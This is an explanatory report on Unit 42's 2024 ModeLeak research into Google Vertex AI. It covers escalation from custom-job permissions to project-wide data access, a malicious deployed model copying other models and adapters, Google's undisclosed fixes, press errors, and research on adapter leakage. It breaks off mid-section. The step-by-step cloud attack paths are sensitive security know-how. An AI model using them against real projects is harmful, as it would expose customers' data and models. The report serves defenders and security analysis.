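# ModeLeak: Unit 42's 2024 research on privilege escalation and model theft in Google Vertex AI

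## How Vertex AI runs customers' code, and what Unit 42 set out to test

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published on 12 November 2024, describes two weaknesses in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for training, tuning and serving machine-learning models. The first let anyone with permission to start a training job access data throughout the customer's project, including data they weren't authorized to see. The second let a malicious model, once deployed, copy the other deployed models in the same project, along with the small files of extra weights that adapt a general language model to a company's needs. Google has since fixed both.

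Unit 42 is the threat research and security consulting arm of Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company. Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty wrote the report (The Hacker News, 2024). Balassiano leads the company's research on AI and cloud security, and Shaty is a senior researcher who specialises in attacks on clouds and databases. Palo Alto Networks sells products for protecting AI systems in the cloud, and the researchers recommend one of them in the report, which is a reason to read their warnings about risk with some care. There is little reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since the researchers show them step by step and Google changed its platform in response.

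Vertex AI dates from May 2021 and is now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Delahunty and Gerstenhaber (2026) introduced the platform in *The new Gemini Enterprise* as the "evolution of Vertex AI". Google's documentation has adopted the new name, though many of its role descriptions still use the old one.

### Projects, permissions and accounts

Google Cloud groups what a customer owns into projects. A project holds storage buckets (roughly, top-level folders of files), database tables, virtual machines and models. An administrator can grant access to the whole project or to single items in it. The project that holds the customer's own data and models is the customer project.

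Google Cloud calls Vertex AI a managed service, meaning that customers use it through an interface and never handle the machines behind it. Those machines sit in a tenant project, which Google owns and dedicates to a single customer. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Vulnerable*, a conference talk that drew on the same research, Balassiano and Shaty (2025) called tenant projects "the backbone of services in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform) and complained that even seasoned specialists misunderstand them. Google says the arrangement is meant to isolate each customer's workloads from those of other customers. Isolation in this sense does not separate a single customer's workloads from each other, and the model-copying attack took place among those workloads.

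Permissions inside a project are narrow. For example, aiplatform.customJobs.create allows its holder to start a custom job. Administrators group permissions into roles and grant them to people or software. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* (identity and access management) gives the example of a role whose only permission is to request predictions from a deployed model. Someone with that role can use the model but cannot control it. Google recommends tailored roles like this because its ready-made ones often include more permissions than a user needs.

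Software gets its permissions through a service account, an identity that a program uses in place of a person's login. Customers create some service accounts themselves. Google creates and manages others, called service agents, so that its services can act on a customer's resources. Many service agents receive their roles automatically. They are outside the customer's project, and the console's list of permissions omits them unless an administrator ticks a box. Google Cloud also tells customers that they cannot access service agents directly. A company may therefore have an identity with broad rights over its data that none of its staff has ever seen. On Vertex AI, code other than Google's own can use such an identity, though customers could easily assume otherwise.

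### From training data to a working endpoint

Suppose a bank wants a model to flag fraudulent payments. The bank keeps its records in the customer project, in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large tables. No Vertex AI code is running yet, and each person's own permissions determine whether they can access the records.

A data scientist at the bank now starts a pipeline, a chain of processing steps that ends in a trained or tuned model. According to Unit 42, the tuning takes place in a tenant project dedicated to the bank, and the custom jobs within it run in a different tenant project. A custom job runs code that the customer supplies as a container image, which packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs so that it behaves the same on any machine. A container is a running copy of the image. The bank can use one of Google's prebuilt images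 or bring its own.

Unless the customer chooses another account, the container runs as the Custom Code Service Agent, according to Google Cloud's guide to service accounts. The bank's code therefore runs on Google's machine, under an identity that Google manages and that has rights in the bank's project. A training job needs some of these rights to read its data and save its results. Google cannot know in advance which buckets a job will need, which is presumably why the default permissions were broad, since a job works at the first attempt if its account can read everything.

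The finished model goes to the model registry, a catalogue in the customer project that can also hold models from elsewhere. When a developer uploads one with Google's Python library, the library first places the files in a storage bucket, and a Vertex AI service agent later reads them from there, according to Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*. The registry runs no customer code, but it stores more than a model's weights. When Unit 42 exported a model, it also found a configuration file that named the container image to run. Importing a stranger's model can therefore mean running the stranger's code, because whoever prepares a model can choose the program that will serve it, and some common model file formats can execute code as they load.

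That software starts when the bank deploys the model to an endpoint, an address where its payment system can send transactions and get predictions back. Deployment takes place in another tenant project. The software runs whatever code the model's image contains, using the online-prediction account, which Google manages but does not count among the Vertex AI service agents. Customers cannot change this account's permissions, but they can replace it with an account of their own. Google Cloud says the account can read the files of the model it serves, and warns customers not to rely on it having any other permission. That warning does not limit what the account can do, and in Unit 42's test the account could do a good deal more than read those files.

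The serving containers run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running many containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Within a cluster, Kubernetes places containers in small units called pods and sorts the pods into groups called namespaces. Kubernetes has its own service accounts and permissions, separate from Google Cloud's. Google links the two systems through a feature named Workload Identity Federation, which lets an account in one correspond to an account in the other, so developers don't need a second set of passwords. The link also means that a program that has gained access to Google Cloud may be able to view what is inside a cluster, which is how Unit 42 moved from one to the other.

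### Tokens, scopes and the confused deputy

A running program has to show which account it is using. On Google's machines, it requests an access token from the metadata service, an internal address that provides information about the machine and its identity. The token is a string of characters that represents the account for a limited time. The program attaches it to each request it sends to BigQuery or Cloud Storage, and the receiving service works out which account the token belongs to and checks that account's permissions. The design is attractive because developers don't have to write passwords into their code, but it also lets any code inside the machine get the token by requesting it, no matter who wrote that code.

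A token is also limited by its OAuth scopes, which restrict the Google services it works with (OAuth is a common standard for delegating access). By default, according to Google Cloud, the metadata service returns a token with every scope set for the machine's service account. A request succeeds only if the scope covers the service *and* the account has the permission. *Double Agents*, Unit 42's later study of AI agents on the same platform, describes tokens whose scopes included Gmail and Google Drive. By default, these tokens could not be used to open mailboxes because the account lacked the matching permission. Scopes can also restrict an account that has too many permissions, but only if they are set narrowly. When Unit 42 examined the online-prediction account again in 2026, its token had the broadest scope that Google Cloud offers, so only the account's permissions limited what the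 token could do.

An analyst might be allowed to start custom jobs in her company's project but not to read its payroll table. If she queries the table directly, BigQuery checks her permissions and rejects the query. If she puts the same query into a custom job, the code runs as the Custom Code Service Agent. The code gets a token from the metadata service and presents it to BigQuery, which checks the service agent's permissions. In Unit 42's test, these covered every BigQuery table in the project, so the query would succeed. Every check works as intended, but the token identifies the service agent rather than the analyst, so BigQuery doesn't check her permissions.

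Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program acts for a user with little authority but uses its own greater authority. XM Cyber, another security company, has applied the term to a related service agent in Vertex AI. The term doesn't fit perfectly here because the user writes the program. Usually, an attacker tricks a fixed program with a crafted request, and the program's developers can add a check that refuses such requests. When the user writes the program, there is no trusted code to hold that check, so the remaining defenses are to give the account fewer permissions or to run the job under a different account.

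Google Cloud now documents one case of the problem in its list of roles, where it notes that permission to create a "reasoning engine", the part of the platform that runs AI agents, "implies read access" to the files in the customer's buckets through a service agent. An administrator would not guess this from the permission's name alone. Google Cloud also acknowledges that it can be hard to tell from the audit logs on whose behalf a service agent acted, and only some service agents record who created the job.

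### Adapters, and why a company would guard them

Unit 42 managed to copy adapters, among other things. A large language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Its developer sets them during a long and expensive training run. A company that wants the model to answer in the company's style, or to know its products, can fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. If this changed all the weights, the company would end up with a full copy of the model for every task. With an adapter, the base model stays the same, and fine-tuning produces a small set of extra weights that change its behaviour.

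Unit 42 does not say which method Vertex AI used to make the adapters in the test, but low-rank adaptation is a common one. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-8 adapter for W learns two thin matrices instead of a full set of corrections. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the tuned model uses W + BA where the base model used W. B and A have 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 together, about 0.4% of the numbers in W. BA cannot represent every possible correction, because each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same eight rows of A, but the corrections it can represent are enough for many tasks.

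An adapter is thus a small file, quick to copy, that contains what the customer added to the model. A thief could use it only with the base model, or with a model similar enough for the adapter's corrections to work.

Collecting good examples and finding out which tuning works can take a company months, and a competitor with the adapter might skip both. The examples may also be confidential. Unit 42 warns that a stolen adapter could expose sensitive information "embedded in fine-tuning patterns". This is plausible, since models sometimes memorise their training data, but the researchers did not demonstrate it by recovering any from an adapter. Google evidently meant tuned language models to stay on the platform, since its console let customers export ordinary machine-learning models but greyed out the export button for tuned language models.

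### The two attackers

Balassiano and Shaty tested Vertex AI against two kinds of attacker. The first has a login in the customer's project, with permission to start custom jobs, and wants to know what else the job's identity can reach. This might be a curious employee, or an outsider with an employee's stolen password. The second has no login, and instead uploads a doctored model to a public repository and waits for a data scientist to import and deploy it. The attacker's code then runs in the tenant project as the online-prediction account.

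The researchers worked in a test environment they had set up and played every role themselves, including the unwary data scientist. Their experiments could therefore measure what each identity could access. The researchers did not try to estimate how often a real team would deploy a stranger's model without checking it.

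## The two attacks in Unit 42's own test project

Balassiano and Shaty ran both attacks in a Google Cloud project that they controlled, so no outside customer lost any data. According to Unit 42, some of the models they copied came from deployments that "other teams" had created there. These teams were presumably colleagues, so the project was a little more like a company's shared workspace than a test setup with planted targets.

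One screenshot in the report lists a model evaluation dated 8 December 2023, about eleven months before publication. Three of the copied container images, each from a separate deployment, have tags dated to the same minute on 17 November 2023, so the tag probably records when Google built the serving software, not when anyone ran the test. Neither date shows how long the weaknesses had existed.

### From starting a job to reading the project's data

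The researchers began the first attack with a login in the customer project and a single permission, aiplatform.customJobs.create. They started a custom job with their own container image, which gave them remote control of the container and let them act as the Custom Code Service Agent.

That account could read, write, create and delete all the storage buckets in the customer project. It could also access every BigQuery table and list every service account. The researchers say they could list, read and export data they should not have been able to access. They do not describe changing or deleting any data, although the account's permissions would have allowed both.

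The analyst who may start jobs but not read the payroll table would therefore get far more than the payroll. Her job could list the company's buckets and show her scanned contracts, customer records and other teams' training data that she had not known about. It could copy any of this to a bucket she can open. It could also edit the examples used to train the company's next model, which might do more lasting harm than reading salaries. Her own permissions would not change, so an administrator who reviewed them afterwards would find only the right to start jobs.

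The account may have had even wider access. Unit 42's screenshot of its permissions includes iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken, which lets the holder request tokens for other service accounts. With a list of those accounts, a job might have been able to act as one with broader rights, though the researchers do not report trying this. On the other hand, they claim access to "all data services in the project" but name only Cloud Storage and BigQuery, and they do not show that the account could read Google Cloud's other databases.

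The attack also reached some of Google's own files. A start-up script on the machine contained details of internal repositories where Google stores container images. The researchers used these details to download images that their original account had no permission to read. They could not establish how serious this was. Google grants access to each repository separately, so access to one does not imply access to others. The researchers also do not say what the images contained, which could range from proprietary code to routine software.

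### From one deployed model to the others

For the second attack, the researchers altered a harmless model so that it would run their program. They imported it and deployed it to an endpoint, as an unwary data scientist might.

The program ran in the tenant project as the online-prediction account. The researchers could not display the account's permissions there, but they could check which ones it had, and these were read-only. Read-only access would have been fairly safe if the account could read only the model it was serving.

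With this account, the researchers could see three Kubernetes clusters in the tenant project. They could also get credentials for the clusters, because Google had linked its cloud accounts to Kubernetes accounts. Inside the cluster that ran their model, they tried and failed to create, update and delete resources, attach to running containers, and execute commands in them. They could still list resources, and the lists included the full address of the image behind each container.

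The researchers could not start a new container to download the images, but they could download them using those addresses and the account's token. They name five images. Two were versions of their own malicious image, and the other three belonged to other teams' deployments on the two remaining clusters. The researchers concluded from this that they could download the image of every deployed model in the project.

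An image contains the software that serves a model. The researchers found the models in storage, with less effort. The account could list and copy every bucket in the tenant project, where Google had placed the files of all deployed models. The researchers used ID numbers to match two of these sets of files to models in the customer project's registry. They also found adapter files for tuned language models. Google had disabled the console's export button for this kind of model, but that did not stop the account from reading the files in storage.

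The researchers copied the models and adapters with the account's ordinary storage permissions, apparently without using the Kubernetes clusters, though most of Unit 42's write-up of this attack covers the move from Google Cloud into Kubernetes. An attacker who wanted only those files could have copied them directly from the storage buckets, so closing the route into Kubernetes would not have protected them.

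Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023), a technical paper from five months before the date on the screenshot, explains why the adapters were there. After training, the platform stored a customer's adapter in a bucket in the tenant project. When a request arrived, the platform loaded the adapter and sent it with the request to a separate service that held the base model. In the paper, Google promised customers "sole access" to their adapters and described encryption and logs of any access by its staff. These measures help against outsiders and careless employees but do little against a program whose account has permission to read the bucket, because Cloud Storage decrypts files for any authorised reader.

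The two attacks were independent. The first let an insider read and change the company's data, while the second let an outsider obtain the company's models but not change them. A company that never imported outside models would have avoided the second attack as Unit 42 staged it, but not the first. A company whose staff were all trustworthy could still have had its models stolen.

An attacker might have combined the two attacks, for example by using the first one's write access to swap a model's files before a colleague deployed it. The researchers did not try this. In 2026 Unit 42 described a different way to get a malicious model deployed, in which the attacker swaps the files while the victim uploads them.

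### The "model-to-model infection" label

Unit 42 calls the second attack a "model-to-model" infection scenario, though the malicious model only copied the other models. Unlike a computer infected with a virus, those models were unchanged and had nothing to pass on, so anyone who later deployed a copy would have got a clean model. Unit 42's diagram of the "infection" ends with the attacker downloading the models and adapters.

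The failed write actions are also evidence against the label. An attacker who could not update anything in the clusters could not have planted code in the other deployments there. Techzine's *Vertex AI vulnerabilities left Google customers exposed* nevertheless said that the flaws made it possible to replace customers' models "with malicious variants". The first attack's write access makes that conceivable, but nobody demonstrated it, and the second attack suggests otherwise. SC Media reported more carefully that the malicious model gained read-only access.

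"Theft" would be a better word. The thief could add malicious code to a stolen model, publish it under a plausible name and wait for another company to deploy it. That would be a kind of spread, but each step would depend on deceiving a person.

### What the tests could not measure

Neither attack reached another customer's data. The researchers do not report trying to reach it, so their work is no evidence that this was possible and only weak evidence that it was not.

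The tests also cannot show whether criminals used either weakness before Google fixed it. Any evidence would be in logs, and customers would have had trouble finding it in their own. In the first attack, the service agent reads the data, so the logs record its name instead of the analyst's. The second attack takes place in a project owned by Google.

The researchers also did not estimate how many projects were at risk. They used default accounts, so the first weakness probably affected many projects that ran custom jobs without choosing another account. The second probably affected many projects with more than one deployed model. Testing one project cannot confirm that Google had set up every other project the same way, and only Google could count the affected projects.

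### What a stolen adapter is worth

Unit 42 describes adapters as "an invaluable target for attackers". The researchers copied adapter files but did not run one with a base model or recover any training data. How useful a stolen adapter is depends on whether the thief can use it and what he can learn from it.

An adapter does not work without its base model, and Google kept the weights of its own base models in a separate service that the attack did not reach. A thief could pay Google to use the same base model but would still need a way to attach the stolen adapter. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the current technical reference for tuning jobs, customers can supply their own model weights only when the base model is open-source. There seems to be no official way to attach a stolen adapter to one of Google's own models.

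Adapters for open-source models would be much more useful to a thief, because anyone can download the base model and run it with the adapter. According to the same reference, tuning jobs for open-source models write their results to a storage path that the customer chooses, so these adapters may now be stored in the kind of bucket that Unit 42's first attack gave access to.

The second question is what an adapter reveals about the examples it was trained on. Since 2025, several groups have studied this, mostly with low-rank adapters and small open models. Their results depend heavily on whether the attacker also has the base model.

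So far, an attacker can learn little from the adapter alone. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained two adapters on each of 18 public datasets from five domains, including medicine and computer code. He then tested whether a simple classifier could identify an adapter's domain when it had not been trained on the other adapter from the same dataset. Using only statistics about the weights, the classifier was right 42% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This result may be luck, because once Rane allowed for the similarity within each pair of adapters, the plausible range was 19% to 64%, which includes the rate for guessing.

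His statistics measured the size of the changes to the base model but not their direction, so a better method might find more. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) kept the directions. Each adapter stores its change as two thin matrices, B and A, which are multiplied together. For any invertible matrix G, BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so two adapters can contain completely different numbers and still change the base model identically. Han and colleagues therefore converted every adapter to a standard form that depends only on the product BA, and trained a second model on the result.

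This worked very well for judging quality, with a correlation of 0.99 between adapters' predicted and real scores on a set of school science questions. It worked much less well for identifying which emotions appeared in the training texts, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for facial features in adapters trained on photographs. A thief might therefore be able to tell a good adapter from a bad one while learning almost nothing about its training text. Both studies also relied on a collection of labelled adapters for the same base model, which would be hard to gather for a model whose adapters Google keeps on its platform.

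An attacker who also has the base model can try to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LoRA-Leak*. A tuned model tends to predict text from its training data better than other text. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the researchers compared the tuned model's predictions with the base model's. Their best attack on a model tuned with medical exam questions scored 0.775 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. The attack is useful only to someone who already has the record and wants to know whether the company trained on it.

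Other methods recover the topic of the training data or a substitute for the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of base and tuned models on unrelated web text. The differences on the first few words alone revealed the topic of the tuning, such as baking or risky investments. Mixing in ordinary text during tuning removed most of this signal, so the method may work less well on a company's more varied training data.

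Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the difference between the two models' weights to select public texts that would shift the base model's weights in the same direction during training. A news classifier trained on 1,000 selected passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 66% for random passages and 88% for the real data. A competitor might find the selected texts useful, but they contain none of the company's records. The method also relies on the model's final layer, which many adapters leave unchanged.

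Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can extract the records themselves. Wang and Li generated 1,000 texts from each of their tuned models in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) and looked for passages copied or paraphrased from the training data. They found almost none with low-rank adapters, even when each training example appeared 20 times. When they tuned all the weights of the same small model on the same repeated data, more than half of the outputs paraphrased that data.

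Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tuned a model on short records containing ID numbers, with 20 passes over the data, and reported that "LoRA [low-rank adaptation] did not prevent memorization". Their attack worked about as well against LoRA as against full fine-tuning. However, they had chosen settings that made memorisation easier, because joining the short records into longer texts had reduced it too much for a useful test.

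Results on hospital records were mixed. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on German discharge summaries, then prompted it with the text that came just before a person's name. The tuned model completed the name correctly once, as did the untuned model. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, the untuned model made 25 correct completions and the tuned model made 91, but both models produced only 15 different names.

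These findings conflict less than they appear to. Wang and Li's attacker knew nothing about the records and hoped the model would repeat some of them. Szep and colleagues' attacker already had most of the document, and Segal and colleagues looked for short numbers that the model had been trained on many times. Unit 42's warning about sensitive information is therefore reasonable for an adapter trained repeatedly on short, repetitive records, if the thief can also run the base model.

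For the adapters of Google's own models, he probably could not. He would have only the weights, and in Rane's experiment these were the least revealing source. The same kind of classifier identified the domain 64% of the time from the tuned model's answers to ordinary questions, so an outsider might learn more about a company's training data by querying its endpoint than by stealing the file. None of these researchers tested an adapter from Vertex AI, whose base models are much larger than most of those they used.

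## Google's fixes, the advice to customers and the press coverage

The only public information about Google's fixes is one sentence from Unit 42, which says the researchers shared their findings with Google and that Google has "since implemented fixes to eliminate these specific issues". The researchers do not describe the fixes or say when Google made them. They do not give a severity score or a CVE number, the public identifier used to track a vulnerability, for either weakness. They also do not provide a disclosure timeline showing when they told Google and how long Google took to respond.

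Unit 42 has added nothing since, and the sentence was the same in August 2026 as in the copy that Palo Alto Networks distributed on the day of publication. Unit 42 gave more detail when it described a different flaw in Vertex AI in 2026, naming the affected software versions and the date of the fix.

The two weaknesses probably needed separate fixes, because they involved different accounts in different projects. Google could have fixed the first by removing permissions from the Custom Code Service Agent, and the second by stopping the online-prediction account from reading other deployments' files, but it may have done something else. The phrase "these specific issues" is narrow and doesn't rule out similar routes to the same data.

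One Google document suggests that the company kept broad default access as a general design. In July 2025, eight months after Unit 42's report, the Japanese version of Google Cloud's access-control guide, *IAM を使用した Vertex AI のアクセス制御*, still described Vertex AI's service agents as having read-only access to all Cloud Storage and BigQuery data in a project. The guide describes the agents as a group, so it doesn't show what the Custom Code Service Agent could do by then, and the translation may have been out of date. Read-only access would still be narrower than the access Unit 42 found, since its test account could also create, change and delete storage buckets.

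### Google's own record

ModeLeak is missing from the Google Cloud security bulletins and release notes where a customer would look first. As of September 2026, the *Security bulletins* for Vertex AI had no entry between 30 October 2023 and 20 February 2026. The separate *Security bulletins* for generative AI has two entries from that period, both about other problems. The *Vertex AI release notes* have no entry for November 2024, and from December 2023 to February 2026 they mention neither ModeLeak nor any cut to a service agent's permissions.

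The release notes mostly announce features and models, so the absence of a fix from them means little. Google records changes to roles, including those of service agents, in Google Cloud's *IAM permissions change log*. A change to the online-prediction account might not appear there either, because the permissions that mattered in Unit 42's test were in a tenant project that Google owns.

The missing bulletin is more interesting, because Google changed its policy on such flaws at about the same time. Software companies have traditionally issued CVE numbers so that customers know what to patch. A flaw in a cloud service often needs no patch from the customer, so providers could fix it without issuing a number. Kovacs reported in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* that Google Cloud had announced it would now assign numbers to critical flaws even when customers didn't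 need to act. It would publish advisories for these flaws among its security bulletins and tag them "exclusively-hosted-service".

Google announced its policy of issuing CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities within a few weeks before or after Unit 42's report. Kovacs describes Google Cloud's bug bounty programme as recent, and Cote and Tulasiram (2024) launched it on 18 October in *Introducing Google Cloud’s new Vulnerability Reward Program*. GBHackers' *Google to Issue CVEs for Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* covered the CVE policy by 7 December. Cyber Security News' *Google To Issue CVEs For Critical Google Cloud Vulnerabilities* described the policy as taking effect immediately.

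Google did not necessarily break this policy by leaving ModeLeak out. The policy covered critical flaws found from then on, and nobody has published Google's rating of the two weaknesses. Google may also have fixed them before the policy began. It may have regarded the first one as an overly permissive default setting, which vendors don't always count as a vulnerability.

However, Google has published bulletins for flaws below that threshold. On 6 December 2024, 24 days after Unit 42's report, Google Cloud issued one for a flaw in how Gemini fetched media files. An attacker already inside a customer's protected network could have sent data out by hiding it in a file's web address. Google rated the flaw medium, gave it a CVE number and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The Vertex AI flaw that let one deployed model copy all the others seems at least as serious.

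Google can also publish a bulletin without a CVE number. It did so in September 2025, when Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* for all its products included an entry on Looker Studio, a data reporting tool. An outside researcher had found ways to read data without authorization. Google rated the problem high severity and said it had fixed the flaws and "found no evidence of exploitation".

Customers have no such statement about ModeLeak, so a company cannot look up which months of its own logs to check or find out whether Google checked the tenant projects for signs of theft. Security teams that rely on CVE numbers to list the flaws affecting them would also have no number to look for. The absence of a bulletin does not show that the weaknesses were minor or that Google left them open.

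A month earlier, Google's head of cloud security had argued in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that AI vendors should share the flaws they have fixed, because otherwise the same flaws may survive on other platforms (Venables, 2024). He gave the example of Vertex AI, where a Google team had found and fixed several previously unknown vulnerabilities before Gemini launched in 2023. The team then found similar ones in another large cloud provider's tuning system. It published its findings, along with some of the changes Google had made to harden Vertex AI.

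ModeLeak is a partial exception to this practice. Unit 42 described the attacks in enough detail for another provider to check its own platform, so Venables's main worry hardly applies. But other providers and customers lack an account of what Google changed and why it expects the change to hold. By contrast, after one of Unit 42's 2026 reports, Google revised its public documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts, as Unit 42 noted.

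### Which measures would have helped

Unit 42 advises customers to let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive or production models, to keep development and test environments separate from production, and to validate every model, even one from a colleague, before deploying it.

All three are about deploying models, so none directly addresses the first attack, which did not involve deploying one. The obvious counterpart for that attack would be to let few people start custom jobs, and to treat that permission as equivalent to reading everything the job's account can read. Google also lets customers run jobs and models under a custom service account that they create and control, a measure Unit 42 does not mention.

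The table applies these measures to the two attacks as Unit 42 staged them.

| Measure | Starting a job to read the project's data | Deploying a malicious model to copy others |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can deploy models | No effect | Leaves fewer people to deceive |
| Test and production are in separate projects | Limits the theft to one project's data | Limits the theft to one project's models |
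| Someone vets every model | No effect | Blocks the attack if the check covers the container image |
| Few people can start custom jobs | Leaves fewer possible attackers | No effect |
| Code runs under a narrow custom service account | Blocks the attack if the company makes the account compulsory | Probably blocks the attack |

Limiting who can deploy models would not by itself have stopped the attack in Unit 42's scenario, because the data scientist was authorized to deploy the model and did not know it was malicious. A smaller group might be better trained, and a second reviewer might notice that the model came from a stranger.

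A reviewer who vetted the model by scanning its weights or measuring its accuracy could have missed the altered container image in Unit 42's test. A rule that allowed only approved images would have stopped that attack, but not one that hid code in the model file itself. Deploying a malicious model to test it would also run the attacker's code before the review was finished.

Keeping test and production work in separate projects is the most important of Unit 42's recommendations. Unit 42 justifies separation as a way to keep attackers from reaching insecure models before anyone has vetted them. The greater benefit is that an unvetted model cannot reach the valuable ones. Each tenant project serves one customer project, so a malicious model deployed from a test project could have copied only the models deployed from that project. Separation would also have contained the first attack, because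 the service agent's broad permissions covered one customer project. It works even if nobody recognises an attack, but it fails if staff copy real customer records or production models into the test project, which is tempting when a model needs realistic data.

### Custom service accounts

Google's guide to custom service accounts describes almost exactly the problem of the analyst and the payroll table. A company may want many people to start jobs in one project but give each person's jobs access to only one BigQuery table or storage bucket. To do this, the customer creates a service account, grants it only the roles the work requires, and names it when starting a job or deploying a model. The container then runs as that account. If the analyst's job queried the payroll table, BigQuery would deny the query because the account doesn't have permission to read that table.

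The person who starts a job also chooses its account, so a dishonest analyst would leave the setting blank to get the Custom Code Service Agent. Custom accounts protect a company from careless employees by default, but it has to enforce their use to be protected from dishonest employees too. It could reject jobs that do not name an approved account, or remove permissions from the service agent, though removing them might break jobs that need them.

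In an attack using a malicious model, the victim, not the attacker, chooses the account when deploying the model, and the attacker's program has to run under it. An account with no rights in the tenant project could not list the buckets there or get credentials for the clusters. Google Cloud says the custom account overrides the container's default access. However, Vertex AI still uses Google's default account to fetch container images, and Unit 42 did not test whether a program inside the container could still have obtained that account's token.

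A carelessly chosen custom account could increase the risk, because a malicious model would have all the permissions that account has in the customer project. If a company tried to avoid errors by giving its models an account that could read every bucket, a malicious model would give an outsider much of the access that an insider gained in the first attack.

Custom accounts have smaller limits too. Google allows 20 per project, region and service, so a large team working in one project and region could not have one for each member. Batch predictions, which process many records at once, still use a service agent to read BigQuery and Cloud Storage, even if the customer has set a custom account. According to its release notes, Google extended custom accounts to more of the platform in 2024. It added support in March for parts of the Feature Store, which supplies data to models, and in May for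 Ray, a system for spreading work across many machines.

Beyond its three measures, Unit 42 recommends one Palo Alto Networks product for overseeing AI systems in the cloud. The researchers write that their findings highlight "the critical need for Prisma Cloud AI Security Posture Management", but they do not show it detecting or stopping either attack. They also leave out a control already built into Vertex AI, which makes the recommendation look more like marketing than advice.

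The researchers documented the service agent's permissions and the copied files, so the main findings do not depend on the sales pitch. The claim that one deployed model could "compromise an entire AI environment" is still open to doubt, because the malicious model had only read access.

### What the press reported

The Hacker News (*Researchers Warn of Privilege Escalation Risks in Google's Vertex AI ML Platform*, 2024), SC Media, Dark Reading, Techzine and eWEEK covered the report within about two weeks. All five correctly said that Google had fixed the weaknesses, and none repeated the recommendation to buy Prisma Cloud. They were less accurate about what had happened and what an attacker could have done.

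*Google Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Customer Data* (Abdullahi, 2024), in eWEEK, had the most misleading headline, though Abdullahi wrote more cautiously in the article that the flaws "may have exposed" models. Most readers would take the headline to mean that customers had lost data, but the only models and data known to have been taken were in Unit 42's test project. The headline is loosely defensible because, before the fix, some customers' data was open to people who should not have had it. Of the five outlets, only SC Media and Dark Reading mentioned that the researchers had used a test environment.

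Several outlets overstated what the attacker could do. The Hacker News wrote that the malicious model could run "arbitrary" commands in the Kubernetes clusters, although Unit 42's attempts to create, change or delete anything there had failed. Techzine mistakenly claimed that attackers could replace customers' models. It also wrote that the second flaw let hackers upload a malicious language model to Vertex AI themselves, but in Unit 42's scenario the victim uploads it, so vetting would help. SC Media followed the report most closely and quoted the researchers' uncertainty about how serious their access to Google's internal repositories was.

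In Dark Reading's *Google AI Platform Bugs Leak Proprietary Enterprise LLMs*, Montalbano treated the two attacks as one. She described the researchers as using a custom job to get into the development environment and then deploying a poisoned model to gain "further access". She also attributed the second flaw to a "malicious model" feature of Vertex AI, but no such feature exists. A 2026 Cloud Security Alliance note also mistakenly presented the attacks as a single chain. A company that believed this might restrict custom jobs and wrongly assume that its models were safe.

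Other details had no source. Abdullahi wrote that Unit 42's findings had prompted "swift action" from Google, but without a disclosure timeline, nobody outside the two companies can say whether Google took days or months. Cyware, a news aggregator, called both vulnerabilities critical, though Unit 42 had not rated them. The label mattered because Google's new CVE policy depended on whether a vulnerability was critical.

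None of the five outlets quoted Google or an outside expert on the Vertex AI findings. The Hacker News quoted Marco Figueroa, a security researcher, but about ChatGPT, in an unrelated item at the end of the article. The coverage therefore does not independently confirm Unit 42's account, and it includes no statement from Google on what the company changed, when, or whether anyone had used the weaknesses first.

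## What later tests of Vertex AI found

Nobody has published an exact rerun of Unit 42's 2024 attacks, but researchers have since reached the same two accounts by other methods. Neither Google nor Unit 42 has described the fixes, so these later results are the best available evidence of what Google changed.

At the fwd:cloudsec conference on 30 June 2025, Balassiano and Shaty reported further flaws they found while studying Vertex AI. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), published through XM Cyber on 15 January, described two ways for a user with few permissions to act as a service agent. Unit 42 published the similarly titled *Double Agents* in March and *Pickle in the Middle* in June.

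| Published | Starting access | Identity reached | What it could read or change | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Probably permission to start a custom job | Not named in the abstract | Full control of a tenant project | None reported |
| January 2026, through Ray | A read-only role | Custom Code Service Agent | Read and write storage and BigQuery | "Working as intended"; report passed to the product team |
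| January 2026, through an AI agent | Permission to update an existing agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Read storage, chats and agents' memories | Same as above |
| March 2026 | Ability to deploy an AI agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Read all storage in the project; download restricted Google images | Revised documentation; advised custom service accounts |
| June 2026 | None in the victim's project | Online-prediction account | Read other deployed models; list BigQuery tables | Fixed the upload flaw; no reported change to the account |

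These four reports are less independent than they look. Three came from Palo Alto Networks, and The Hacker News also quoted Shaty, who co-wrote ModeLeak, on *Double Agents* in *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts*.

### The account that runs training jobs

In the first 2024 attack, a custom job gave the researchers the permissions of the Custom Code Service Agent. Shparaga and Hasson later reached the same service account through Ray on Vertex AI. Vertex AI attaches this account by default to the Ray cluster's head node, the machine that coordinates the others.

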